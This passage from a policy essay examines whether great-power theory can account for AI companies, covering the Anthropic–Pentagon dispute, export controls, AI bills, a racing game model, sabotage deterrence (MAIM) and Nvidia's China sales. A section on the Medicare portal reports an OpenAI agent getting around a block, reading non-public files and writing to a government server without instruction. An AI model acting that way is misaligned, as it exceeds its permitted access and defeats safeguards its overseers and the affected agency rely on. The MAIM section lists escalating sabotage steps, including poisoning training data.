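But Lin's injunction came during the same war, and it blocked the most dangerous part of the punishment, a ban on dealings between Anthropic and any company that does business with the military. Anthropic could bear losing the Pentagon's own business, but Amazon and Google both sell to the military and supply most of Anthropic's computing power. The government did not even defend Hegseth's announcement of the ban in court. In the model's terms, American courts lowered C, which made it easier for a company to refuse, while Ant Group had no comparable protection.

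Critics of Lin's ruling think the courts interfered too much. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair point about military planning, but it is a better argument for the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, which Lin also accepted, than for a ban on unrelated business.

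The balance between the courts and the executive may change again. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive, and expects the full court to rehear Anthropic's case. A decision by the full court could determine how much the US government can demand from every AI company that sells to it, but a theory that treats the state as a single actor cannot account for such a decision.

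Courts are also slow. Anthropic waited almost six months for a final ruling in San Francisco and more than six in Washington, while the June export order began and ended in under three weeks. A company that relies on judges for protection needs either enough money to survive until they rule or an emergency injunction like the one Lin granted in March.

### Powers that Washington still lacks

The US government used procurement law against Anthropic in March and export law in June. Neither was meant for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer that sold nothing to the government and offered its model only to Americans would be largely out of reach of both. Bills before Congress would add what some legislators think is missing from the law.

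*Transformer*, a newsletter on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they would do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
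- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. None of these proposals is law, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed.

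The bills are evidence against the strong claim that the government already controls the companies, since it would not need a new law to get a power it already had. They are weaker evidence that the companies are beyond its control, because developers know that Congress could pass one of the bills quickly after a serious accident.

The three main proposals would mostly strengthen the government's power to stop a company, already its strongest kind of compulsion. As *Transformer* describes them, they would not help a government that wants a company to build something or to permit a use the company opposes. If the MONITOR Act had been in force in February 2026, Hegseth could have used an approval rule to get his clause only if the regulator was willing to hold back a model for reasons unrelated to its safety.

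## Do company motives change how states treat each other?

A realist can grant that frontier developers are hard to replace and sometimes defy their governments, and still think this changes little about how states treat each other. Washington and Beijing would compete over AI whoever built it, because each fears what the other could do with it. Similarly, a shipyard strike before 1914 delayed some battleships but didn't determine whether Britain and Germany had a naval race.

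Companies would matter more if their own aims led governments to treat each other differently. A company might do something abroad that a rival state blames on the company's government. Or it might keep racing to develop AI when both governments would rather slow down, so that neither government could credibly promise the other to do so.

### What the companies want

AI companies need a great deal of revenue to justify what they spend. Ferguson discusses forecasts that large technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. At the top of that range, a 10 per cent return would mean $900 billion of profit a year, which he estimates would require $2.7 trillion in revenue. Companies with investors to repay on this scale can't easily do nothing while a competitor releases a better model.

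A developer's incentives also depend on where its revenue comes from. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes sales to businesses, consumers and governments from a company's use of its own models. Businesses and governments tend to be cautious customers, which gives a developer some reason to invest in safety. Consumers often can't judge the risks, and other people may bear part of the harm. A company that keeps its best model for internal use has the least reason to tell anyone about it, so its own government and rival governments have to guess what the model can do.

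Founders are motivated by their convictions as well as their investors' interests. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they compete at the frontier because they think it is better to have a safety-minded developer there. In a May 2026 statement that Ferguson quotes, the company said that the United States must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party and asked Washington "to lock in a 12-24 month lead", partly by tightening export controls on chips.

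Nvidia, which makes its money by selling chips, lobbied against the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let it sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. So two American companies pressed for opposite policies towards China, each in line with its own business interests. The H200 decision may still have had little to do with lobbying. Officials also made a case based on national power, arguing that Chinese customers who depend on Nvidia have less reason to help Huawei catch up.

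Employees can also have their own aims. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI researchers and engineers are geopolitical actors, because they can act politically and because they design systems that take on their values. Their scarce skills also give them bargaining power with their employers. The best example is from 2018, when staff protests led Google to back out of Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. But other companies took over the work. By May 2025 Palantir's Maven system had more than 20,000 users in the American military, according to Ferguson, and it later supported the war in Iran. The protest had little effect on what the United States could do, as a realist would expect as long as another supplier is willing.

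### Ferguson's two races

Ferguson compares the race among American AI companies to the war between the five families in *The Godfather*, who fight over the new narcotics trade. He thinks a regulator would be as unable to restrain the companies as the FBI was to restrain the Mafia in the 1950s. He reads Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos, as a threat to Anthropic's competitors.

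Ferguson compares the race between the superpowers to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In his account, competition among companies feeds this race because it produced Mythos, which gave the United States a lead of at least six months in a capability that could cripple Chinese computer systems. China therefore has a reason to act before the United States uses that capability. Ferguson thinks the obvious move would be to take control of TSMC, perhaps without an invasion. Beijing could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist.

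If this is right, a company's work on a new product could help cause a crisis over Taiwan. But the evidence is thin, because Ferguson mostly infers China's fears from its position. The Chinese official he quotes, the head of state security, calls for research into the risks of frontier technologies and protection of strategic assets, which falls far short of preparing to seize a chipmaker. The Mafia comparison has also become less convincing since Ferguson's paper, which is dated June 2, 2026. Later that month, an export order took Anthropic's newest models offline within days, while the FBI never controlled the five families so easily.

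*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) nearly reverses Ferguson's worry. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of present AI development. They rate the risk of war as medium if private companies lead under light regulation, and high if the US government runs a national project to dominate AI. A rival may be less alarmed by products that anyone can buy than by a secret government laboratory. The ratings are judgements, and the paper considers the company-led world extremely unsafe for other reasons, including the race among the companies.

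Ferguson proposes that the companies make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and that the United States and China negotiate arms control for AI, as Washington and Moscow did for nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The agreement between companies might break competition law, because rivals would be agreeing not to sell something. CNAS recommends that the government set out when AI companies may coordinate on safety. Ferguson also expects calmer relations between the superpowers to reduce the companies' need to behave like gangsters. A simple model suggests that this may not be enough.

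### Two states and two companies

In this model, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each gets 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races alone, 1 if it restrains alone, and 2 if both race. These numbers are only illustrative.

A state that expects its rival to restrain does best by restraining too, because 4 is more than 3. If it expects the rival to race, it should race, because 2 is more than 1. So mutual restraint can last once both sides believe in it, but a race can last as well. If q is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is the better choice when

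4q + 1(1 − q) > 3q + 2(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 1/2. Waltz discussed a similar problem in his first book, using Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

Now one company in each country makes the decision. Each company's payoff is half its nation's payoff, plus 1 if it races. The extra 1 stands for revenue, investors' approval and the founders' wish to be first. In the last column, a company that races also faces an expected penalty p, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity.

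| What each side does | Its state's payoff | Its company's payoff | Company's payoff with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| It races, rival restrains | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 − p |
| It restrains, rival races | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 − p |

Without a penalty, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing gets it 2.5 instead of 2, and if the other races, racing gets it 2 instead of 0.5. So both race, and each nation gets 2 when it could have had 4. Only the decision-maker has changed, not the states' interests or relative strength. The companies don't benefit either, because each gets 2, the same as if both had held back.

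An expected penalty of at least 0.5 makes mutual restraint stable again, because a company can no longer gain by racing against a rival that restrains. Above 1.5, restraint is best whatever the rival does. Between those values, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both possible, as they were for the states.

Neither government will want to impose the heavy penalty alone, because its company would restrain while the foreign one raced, and the nation would get 1 instead of 2. But if the other government already enforces such a penalty, doing the same gets the nation 4 instead of 3. The governments therefore face the original game again, with "enforce" in place of "restrain".

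A lighter penalty of 1 carries less risk. If the other government does nothing, the company at home still races and the nation still gets 2. But the penalty achieves nothing until the other government adopts one too, so a government has little reason to pay for inspectors. Better relations between the superpowers therefore might not slow the companies down. To slow them, each government would have to police its own companies and believe that the other was doing the same.

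### What the model leaves out

A realist could reply by raising the payoff for racing alone to 5. Each state would then race whatever it expected its rival to do, and handing the decision to a company would make no difference. Mearsheimer would presumably choose a number like that, because he thinks the safest state is one far stronger than its neighbours. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a state would gain more from racing alone than from mutual restraint.

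One reason to choose a lower number is that leads in AI may not last. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks that a lead of a year or two is achievable by 2028 and would be "enormously advantageous".

The model also assumes only one company per country. The United States has three leading developers, and OpenAI would have reason to race against Anthropic and Google even if every Chinese laboratory closed. One company's restraint would then do little to slow the country as a whole, and a penalty would have to apply to all three. But founders who feared the technology enough might put a negative value on racing and hold back without any penalty.

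The model assumes that each side's expectations of the other are fixed, but companies try to influence them. Abiri collects examples. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. Leading the Future, the political group backed by OpenAI's president, argues that rules on AI would help China win. If officials come to put the chance of Chinese restraint below one half, the state will want to race for its own reasons and won't penalise its companies for racing.

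In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new AI models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a weaker version on June 2. Abiri concludes that this argument against regulation persists because it serves powerful interests, including technology companies. It does serve them, but it could still be true, and Trump may have believed it without companies persuading him.

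### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a penalty that doesn't depend on a company's own government. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time and later joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

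Their argument is that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals either way. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every state knows this, none should dare to make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could escalate in steps:

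1. Spy on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly damage the training data or the model, so that the result disappoints.
3. Attack the data centre's computers, cooling or power supply openly by cyber means.
4. Strike the data centre or its power plant physically.
5. Attack or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think sabotage is much easier than defence. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so sabotage can look like an accident. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

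The paper denies advocating attacks and compares itself to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. But it goes beyond description by advising states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack.

In the model, threatening a foreign company solves the problem of enforcing alone. Suppose China can credibly threaten the American company with an expected loss above 1.5, and the United States makes no threat. The American company shows restraint, the Chinese one races, and China gets 3 instead of 2. If the United States also threatens the Chinese company, both companies show restraint and each nation gets 4. Each government gains by making the threat, whatever the other does. This assumes that threats have no downside for the government making them and never lead to war, which are strong assumptions when the threats involve missiles.

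### When the project belongs to a company

*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that corporations are financing the race to superintelligence, but it mostly treats deterrence as a matter between states and their AI projects. A threat deters only if someone who hears it can stop the project and would suffer if the threat were carried out. Beijing might warn Washington about a training run that Washington didn't order, can't fully see and may have no clear legal power to halt. It could warn the company directly, but the company may expect the American military to protect it. The company would also keep most of the profit from racing but share the danger of a strike with the whole country.

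The location and shared use of data centres also complicate attacks on AI projects. Stargate UAE belongs partly to American companies but stands in Abu Dhabi, so a missile strike on it would also be an attack on the Emirates. Chinese companies rent chips outside China. A cloud data centre may serve banks and hospitals as well as an AI developer, so disabling it could hurt thousands of unrelated customers. A company that spreads its computing over several countries to get cheap electricity makes sabotage harder without meaning to.

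Barnett and Scher think mutual sabotage keeps the peace only while states can see and reach each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival great power watch and interfere. No company aims for that level of security. OpenAI, for example, has commercial reasons to hide its methods from Anthropic and Google, and the same precautions make it harder for China to judge how close OpenAI is to something dangerous.

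A government that had no part in the project would still have to decide how to respond to an attack on its territory. Few governments could ignore a foreign missile strike just because it hit a private company's building. So a company's decision could start a conflict between two states even though neither wanted the project.

The best reply for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is that a company's project may be easier to deter than a government's. They write that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A developer that has borrowed billions for its data centres also has a lot to lose, and a cyberattack can reach a project in any country. If the attacker can't reach the project, it can threaten something else that the developer's government values. Even if Washington weren't already directing OpenAI, such a threat would give it a strong reason to start.

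This reply works fairly well for very large training runs inside the United States or China. Rivals can see the buildings from space, and both governments are better at stopping companies than at making them build things. But the June export order applied to models already on sale, and a training run inside a company exports nothing, so stopping one might require a different law. The paper's claim that MAIM "already describes" relations between the AI superpowers assumes a degree of control over companies that at least one of them may not yet have.

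### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without being told to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York on September 24, Anthony Albanese said OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked the model's requests, the model got around the block, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get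 non-public data from another Australian health agency.

The damage was small. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The delay in reporting the breach angered the government more. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs. It told Services Australia, the agency in charge, on September 10, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

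Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident", and promised money for Australian cyber defences. In October the company answered questions from an Australian inquiry and admitted that its first responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

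This was diplomacy between a state and a foreign company, much as Strange and Stopford described. Australia still had the powers of a state. It set up a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal, and it plans AI legislation for 2027. But the government learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it.

Great-power theories explain the acts of states, and this act is hard to attribute to a state. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is generally responsible for private conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. Nothing suggests that the US government did any of these. OpenAI had asked for research, not a break-in. Even so, a journalist at the press conference asked Albanese whether a state was behind it.

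Australia is an American ally, so the mistake was easy to forgive. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to a company that works with the Pentagon, and Chinese military researchers have treated an American-owned laboratory as part of American power before. The American government could truthfully have denied any involvement, but it would have struggled to prove that it wasn't involved, and it might not have known about the breach for months. In Mearsheimer's theory, states are uncertain about one another's intentions, and in this case a state might look for the intention behind an act that no government or person had intended. The Australian case shows that such acts happen, but not that a rival government has yet misread one.

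### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer can ask a frontier model a huge number of questions and train its own model to give similar answers, which may cost much less than discovering the methods itself. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026).

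American companies had complained first. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In May 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of illicitly extracting American innovations and asked for a clampdown.

Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. So the accusation may be largely about a breach of contract between companies. Yet the two governments argued about it. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The Chinese companies had an ordinary commercial reason to use distillation and didn't need an order from Beijing.

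A defender of the state-centric view could answer that Washington is right to hold China responsible for distillation, because Beijing benefits from it and could probably forbid it. That is reasonable as policy, but it makes China responsible for tolerating distillation, not for choosing it as a move against the United States.

Distillation's effect on the balance of power depends on how much it has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, companies have changed the relative strength of two great powers by breaking other companies' terms of service. But if distillation was only one factor, Washington may have turned a largely commercial grievance into a larger dispute with China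 than the facts justify. American developers had an interest in such a dispute because they lose customers to cheaper Chinese models. Washington also has its own reasons for wanting to keep its lead, so the accusation alone isn't enough to tell whether the companies' motives or the government's mattered.

A successful clampdown on distillation would protect the companies' revenue, but it could also give Beijing more reason to sabotage their data centres. A state that can copy its rival's models within months has less to fear from being behind. The lead of one to two years that Anthropic wants may put China at a disadvantage that, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a superpower would not accept.

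## What a theory covering these actors would need to contain

Waltz thought a theory without states at its centre would be needed only if other actors came to rival the great powers, and no AI company does. But one company's chief executive refused satellite service for a military operation against a great power, and other companies may have narrowed the gap between the United States and China by copying American models. A theory centred on the great powers can still need to account for such choices. To do so, it would need seven things that existing theories omit or treat too loosely.

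### Which actors count

A theory should choose which actors to include in its account of an event by whether the outcome would have changed if they had chosen differently, and whether somebody else could have taken their place in time. Waltz chose actors by their overall strength, and the technopolar writers often choose them by size or fame, but neither approach is a good guide to who affects a particular event.

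SpaceX counts under this rule for the Ukrainian drone mission because Ukraine had no other satellite service ready. Google doesn't count for Project Maven because other companies took over its work. The same company can therefore count for one outcome and not for another, which rules out any fixed list of the world's powers.

The rule is harder to apply to the American frontier developers as a group. The US government can replace any one of them fairly quickly, but might need two years to replace them all. Yet the developers compete and nobody directs them jointly, so the group can't choose anything. The government's dependence on the industry is therefore a condition it has to live with, like dependence on imported oil. The total number of attacks by criminal gangs is a similar condition. It matters to governments, even though removing almost any one gang would have made little difference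 to the attacks of autumn 2026. A theory needs to include both conditions as well as actors.

Analysts cannot rerun history to see what would have happened, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what competitors were selling at the time and what people wrote before the decision.

### Several kinds of capability

Waltz combined each state's capabilities into a single total. For AI, this total leaves out too much detail, because the number of poles an analyst counts depends on who they think controls the chips.

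Srivastava and Bullock distinguish three kinds of power that both governments and companies can have. Instrumental power is direct and visible, as when a company pays for an election campaign. Structural power, much as in Strange's account, comes from an advantageous position. Discursive power is influence over what people want and regard as normal. Researchers can track campaign spending much more easily than they can tell whether a company has changed what officials believe about China.

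A theory of AI politics also has to treat at least armed force, legal authority, money, computing power and skill in training models as separate resources. Adding them up makes sense only when the owner can turn one into another in the time available. The US government could turn money into data centres within a few years, but it can't turn aircraft carriers into a trained model. Anthropic can't use a trained model to get the legal authority to arrest people.

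### Control that an observer can measure

Waltz treated a company's freedom as something governments permit, which makes control look complete even when nobody has tried to use it. Neoclassical realists let control vary, but they sometimes infer it from the result they want to explain. An observer can avoid this by checking four things before a dispute begins:

- Law: whether a statute already lets the government give the order, and how courts have read it.
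- Location: how much of the company's computing power, staff and revenue is within the government's reach.
- Alternatives: how soon the government could get the same thing from another supplier.
- Knowledge: whether officials can find out what the company is doing without its help.

The theory would need to score a government's power to stop a company separately from its power to make the company produce something. A government may have nearly complete power to stop companies but little power to make them produce what it wants. China could halt Ant's share sale, for example, but DeepSeek could not train its model on Huawei's chips.

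The indicators can also change quickly. On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that closes much of the gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The legal part of American control therefore increased on a known date, regardless of how the next dispute turns out.

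### Aims, and who holds them

To tell whether a company obeyed a government or agreed with it, an observer needs a record of what the company asked for before the government decided. Later accounts can't replace that record, because both sides then have a reason to say they got what they wanted.

States and companies also contain people with different aims, so treating either as one decision-maker can mislead. But a theory can't include every internal disagreement. It could reasonably include only those between groups that can act without each other's consent. American courts belong in the theory because they can suspend a cabinet secretary's order. So do the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, which treated Anthropic in opposite ways. Inside a company, the relevant groups are investors who can withdraw their money, founders with enough votes to overrule them, and researchers who can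 leave for a competitor.

### Dependence across borders

Great-power theories usually assign each capability to one country. An American AI chip may need a Taiwanese factory and Dutch machinery, so the country that owns the design may be unable to produce the chip.

Keohane and Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) draws a useful distinction between sensitivity, which is how much a disruption hurts before the victim has had time to adapt, and vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts afterwards. Huawei was highly sensitive to the loss of TSMC's chips in 2020, but by 2023 it had found a Chinese factory to make its chips and was less vulnerable than it had first appeared. A theory based only on sensitivity would have exaggerated Washington's power over the company.

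### Diffusion over time

A theory covering these actors would need to account for how long a lead in AI lasts. Suppose a developer has a capability L months before others do and needs U months to use it to lasting effect. The lead makes a permanent difference only if L is greater than U.

Open-weight models are about half a year behind the leading models in skill at attacking computers. That lead can be long enough to protect a large software company but much too short to protect a hospital with old systems.

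### When a theory of states is enough

A larger theory should say when its extra parts are unnecessary. For a company, the analyst can ask three questions in order:

1. Could the company's choice change the outcome, with nobody able to replace it in time?
2. Does the company want something that its government doesn't?
3. Is the government's control over the relevant decision incomplete?

If any answer is no, a theory can count the company as part of its state, and ordinary great-power theory is enough. It also doesn't need to treat small groups as separate actors as long as their attacks don't change how the great powers treat one another.

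The ordinary theory may be enough to explain negotiations between governments. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, studied talks at the United Nations and similar bodies up to mid-2025. Many companies and other organisations took part, but states kept the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out commitments. This gives the state-centric view some support, though most of the commitments were not legally binding, so companies had little reason to fight over them.

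A long war would probably have the same effect, because governments take wider legal powers in wartime and companies may come to share their aims. The United States controlled its car makers much more closely in 1943 than in 1938. How far a theory needs to include companies can therefore change even if the companies themselves stay the same.

### How the existing theories compare

The table rates six candidate theories on the seven requirements. "Yes" means the theory has a worked-out account, and "partly" means it has useful pieces of one.

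| Theory | Who counts | Kinds of capability | State control | Aims | Dependence | Diffusion | When states are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclassical realism | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Moravcsik's liberalism | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Weaponized interdependence | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hybrid sovereignty | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
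| Technopolar thesis | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Diffusion theories | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |

Neoclassical realism is the easiest to turn back into ordinary great-power theory, because without its domestic variables it is close to Waltz's theory. But it does not account for a company that acts abroad for its own reasons, and it lacks an independent measure of state control.

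Weaponized interdependence comes closest to providing that measure, since it covers where a hub is and what a government can legally order. But it doesn't explain a government's aims, such as why the government wanted the June export order or gave it up. Moravcsik's theory explains where a government's aims come from, but in it companies affect the world mostly by influencing their own state, so it would have trouble explaining Musk's decision about Starlink.

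Hybrid sovereignty has the fullest account of the kinds of power, since Srivastava and Bullock distinguish three, but it has no rule for who prevails. The technopolar thesis treats companies' choices as important but has no criteria for which companies count or when a government can stop them. Diffusion theories explain how a capability reaches new users but explain much less about the politics where it originates. An analyst could not use them to determine whether Beijing is likely to stop Chinese developers from publishing their model weights.

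A theory covering these actors could take its account of control and dependence from Farrell and Newman, its account of states' aims from Moravcsik, and its account of timing from the diffusion theories. Combining these parts is harder than the table suggests, because realists and Moravcsik disagree about where a state's aims come from. The most useful cases for comparing their views are ones in which a government's policy changes while its relative power hardly changes.

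### Nvidia's sales to China

American policy on selling AI chips to China changed several times in 2025 and 2026. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips since 2022, but Nvidia could still sell a weaker one, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned the H20 too. Four months later it allowed sales again in return for a 15 per cent fee, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Beijing then kept the H20 out and told Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips. Some experts thought this was a tactic to get better chips from Washington.

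On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. He had recently met Xi Jinping, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the change that the Commerce Department made in January, when it began to review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The government would collect its 25 per cent share through a tariff, because the chips would pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

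That same week, Chinese customs officials said the H200 was not permitted. Other officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary, which a person briefed on the meetings called "basically a ban for now" (The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*). President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, complained that China was rejecting the chip and outsmarting American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

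In July a US official told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing was preparing to let leading AI companies apply for a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted temporary relief from a shortage of training chips and had not given up on self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August.

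By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Huang resigned the following week amid a personal scandal with alleged Chinese links. On November 15, the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips. Two days later, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

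### What a state-only account gets right

A theory of states explains Beijing's conduct well. Chinese companies badly wanted the H200, which could do things Chinese chips could not. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing still held back hundreds of thousands of chips because it didn't want to rely on American technology. Waltz would have expected a great power to accept a disadvantage like that to stay independent.

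It also explains why so little trade took place. Nvidia wanted to sell and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted to buy, but the American and Chinese governments both had to agree. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten buyers, so if they all had the same allowance, it was willing to license up to a million chips. Beijing's reported limit was less than a fifth of that.

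Under the rule for including actors, both governments count in explaining what crossed the Chinese border. Nvidia hardly counts, because any extra chips it could have shipped to Hong Kong would have been added to the pile there.

### What it misses

Washington's changes of policy are harder to explain by relative power. Between April 2025 and November 2026 it banned one chip, allowed it for a fee, allowed a much better one, and then tightened the rules on remote access. The balance of power between the United States and China did not change back and forth that quickly. A realist can defend a ban as a way to hold back a rival, or a sale as a way to keep the rival dependent. The Commerce Department made the second argument, saying in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen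 national security". Because realism can justify both policies, it doesn't explain why the government chose a ban in April and sales in December.

Nvidia probably counts as an actor in the American decision because of its lobbying, though nobody can be sure that the company changed the result. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang's argument that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He had access to the president and a strong commercial interest in the result. But the December decision also followed trade talks with China in which Washington could offer chips, and the published record isn't enough to separate the two causes. Another supplier might also have made the same case, because the January rule covered AMD's comparable chip.

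Its influence over the November rule is equally uncertain. The Wall Street Journal called the rule a sign of how the "Jensen Huang saga" was affecting policy, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule did appear within days of Huang's resignation, but the Journal also called it "long-awaited", and officials are unlikely to have written such a detailed rule in a few days. His departure may explain the rule's timing better than its contents. Morrison Foerster mentions another domestic cause, the expectation that Congress was about to scrutinize the administration's chip policy much more closely.

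The American government was also divided. The Commerce Department announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Departments don't usually announce that others wrote their rules. The wording shows that the department in charge of licences was not setting policy, though it doesn't prove that Commerce objected.

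Measuring dependence in both directions helps to explain Nvidia's decision to stop selling AI chips to China. Its licensed sales there were about 2 per cent of its quarterly revenue, which Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) put at $115.8 billion, so it could give them up without much immediate harm. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The decision is evidence of American control only if Nvidia was anticipating what Washington wanted, and it may instead have stopped because Beijing wasn't letting the chips in.

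Finally, official permission is a poor measure of how much computing power China obtained. Small quantities of H200s entered through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion, more than fourteen times the value of licensed H200 sales. Those orders may not all be filled, and the cards are less useful for training large models. A careful analyst could include all this in an account that treats only states as actors, but one who followed only the two governments' announcements would probably have missed it.

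### Predictions that could fail

The requirements lead to four predictions about the next few years. Each comes with an observation that would count against it.

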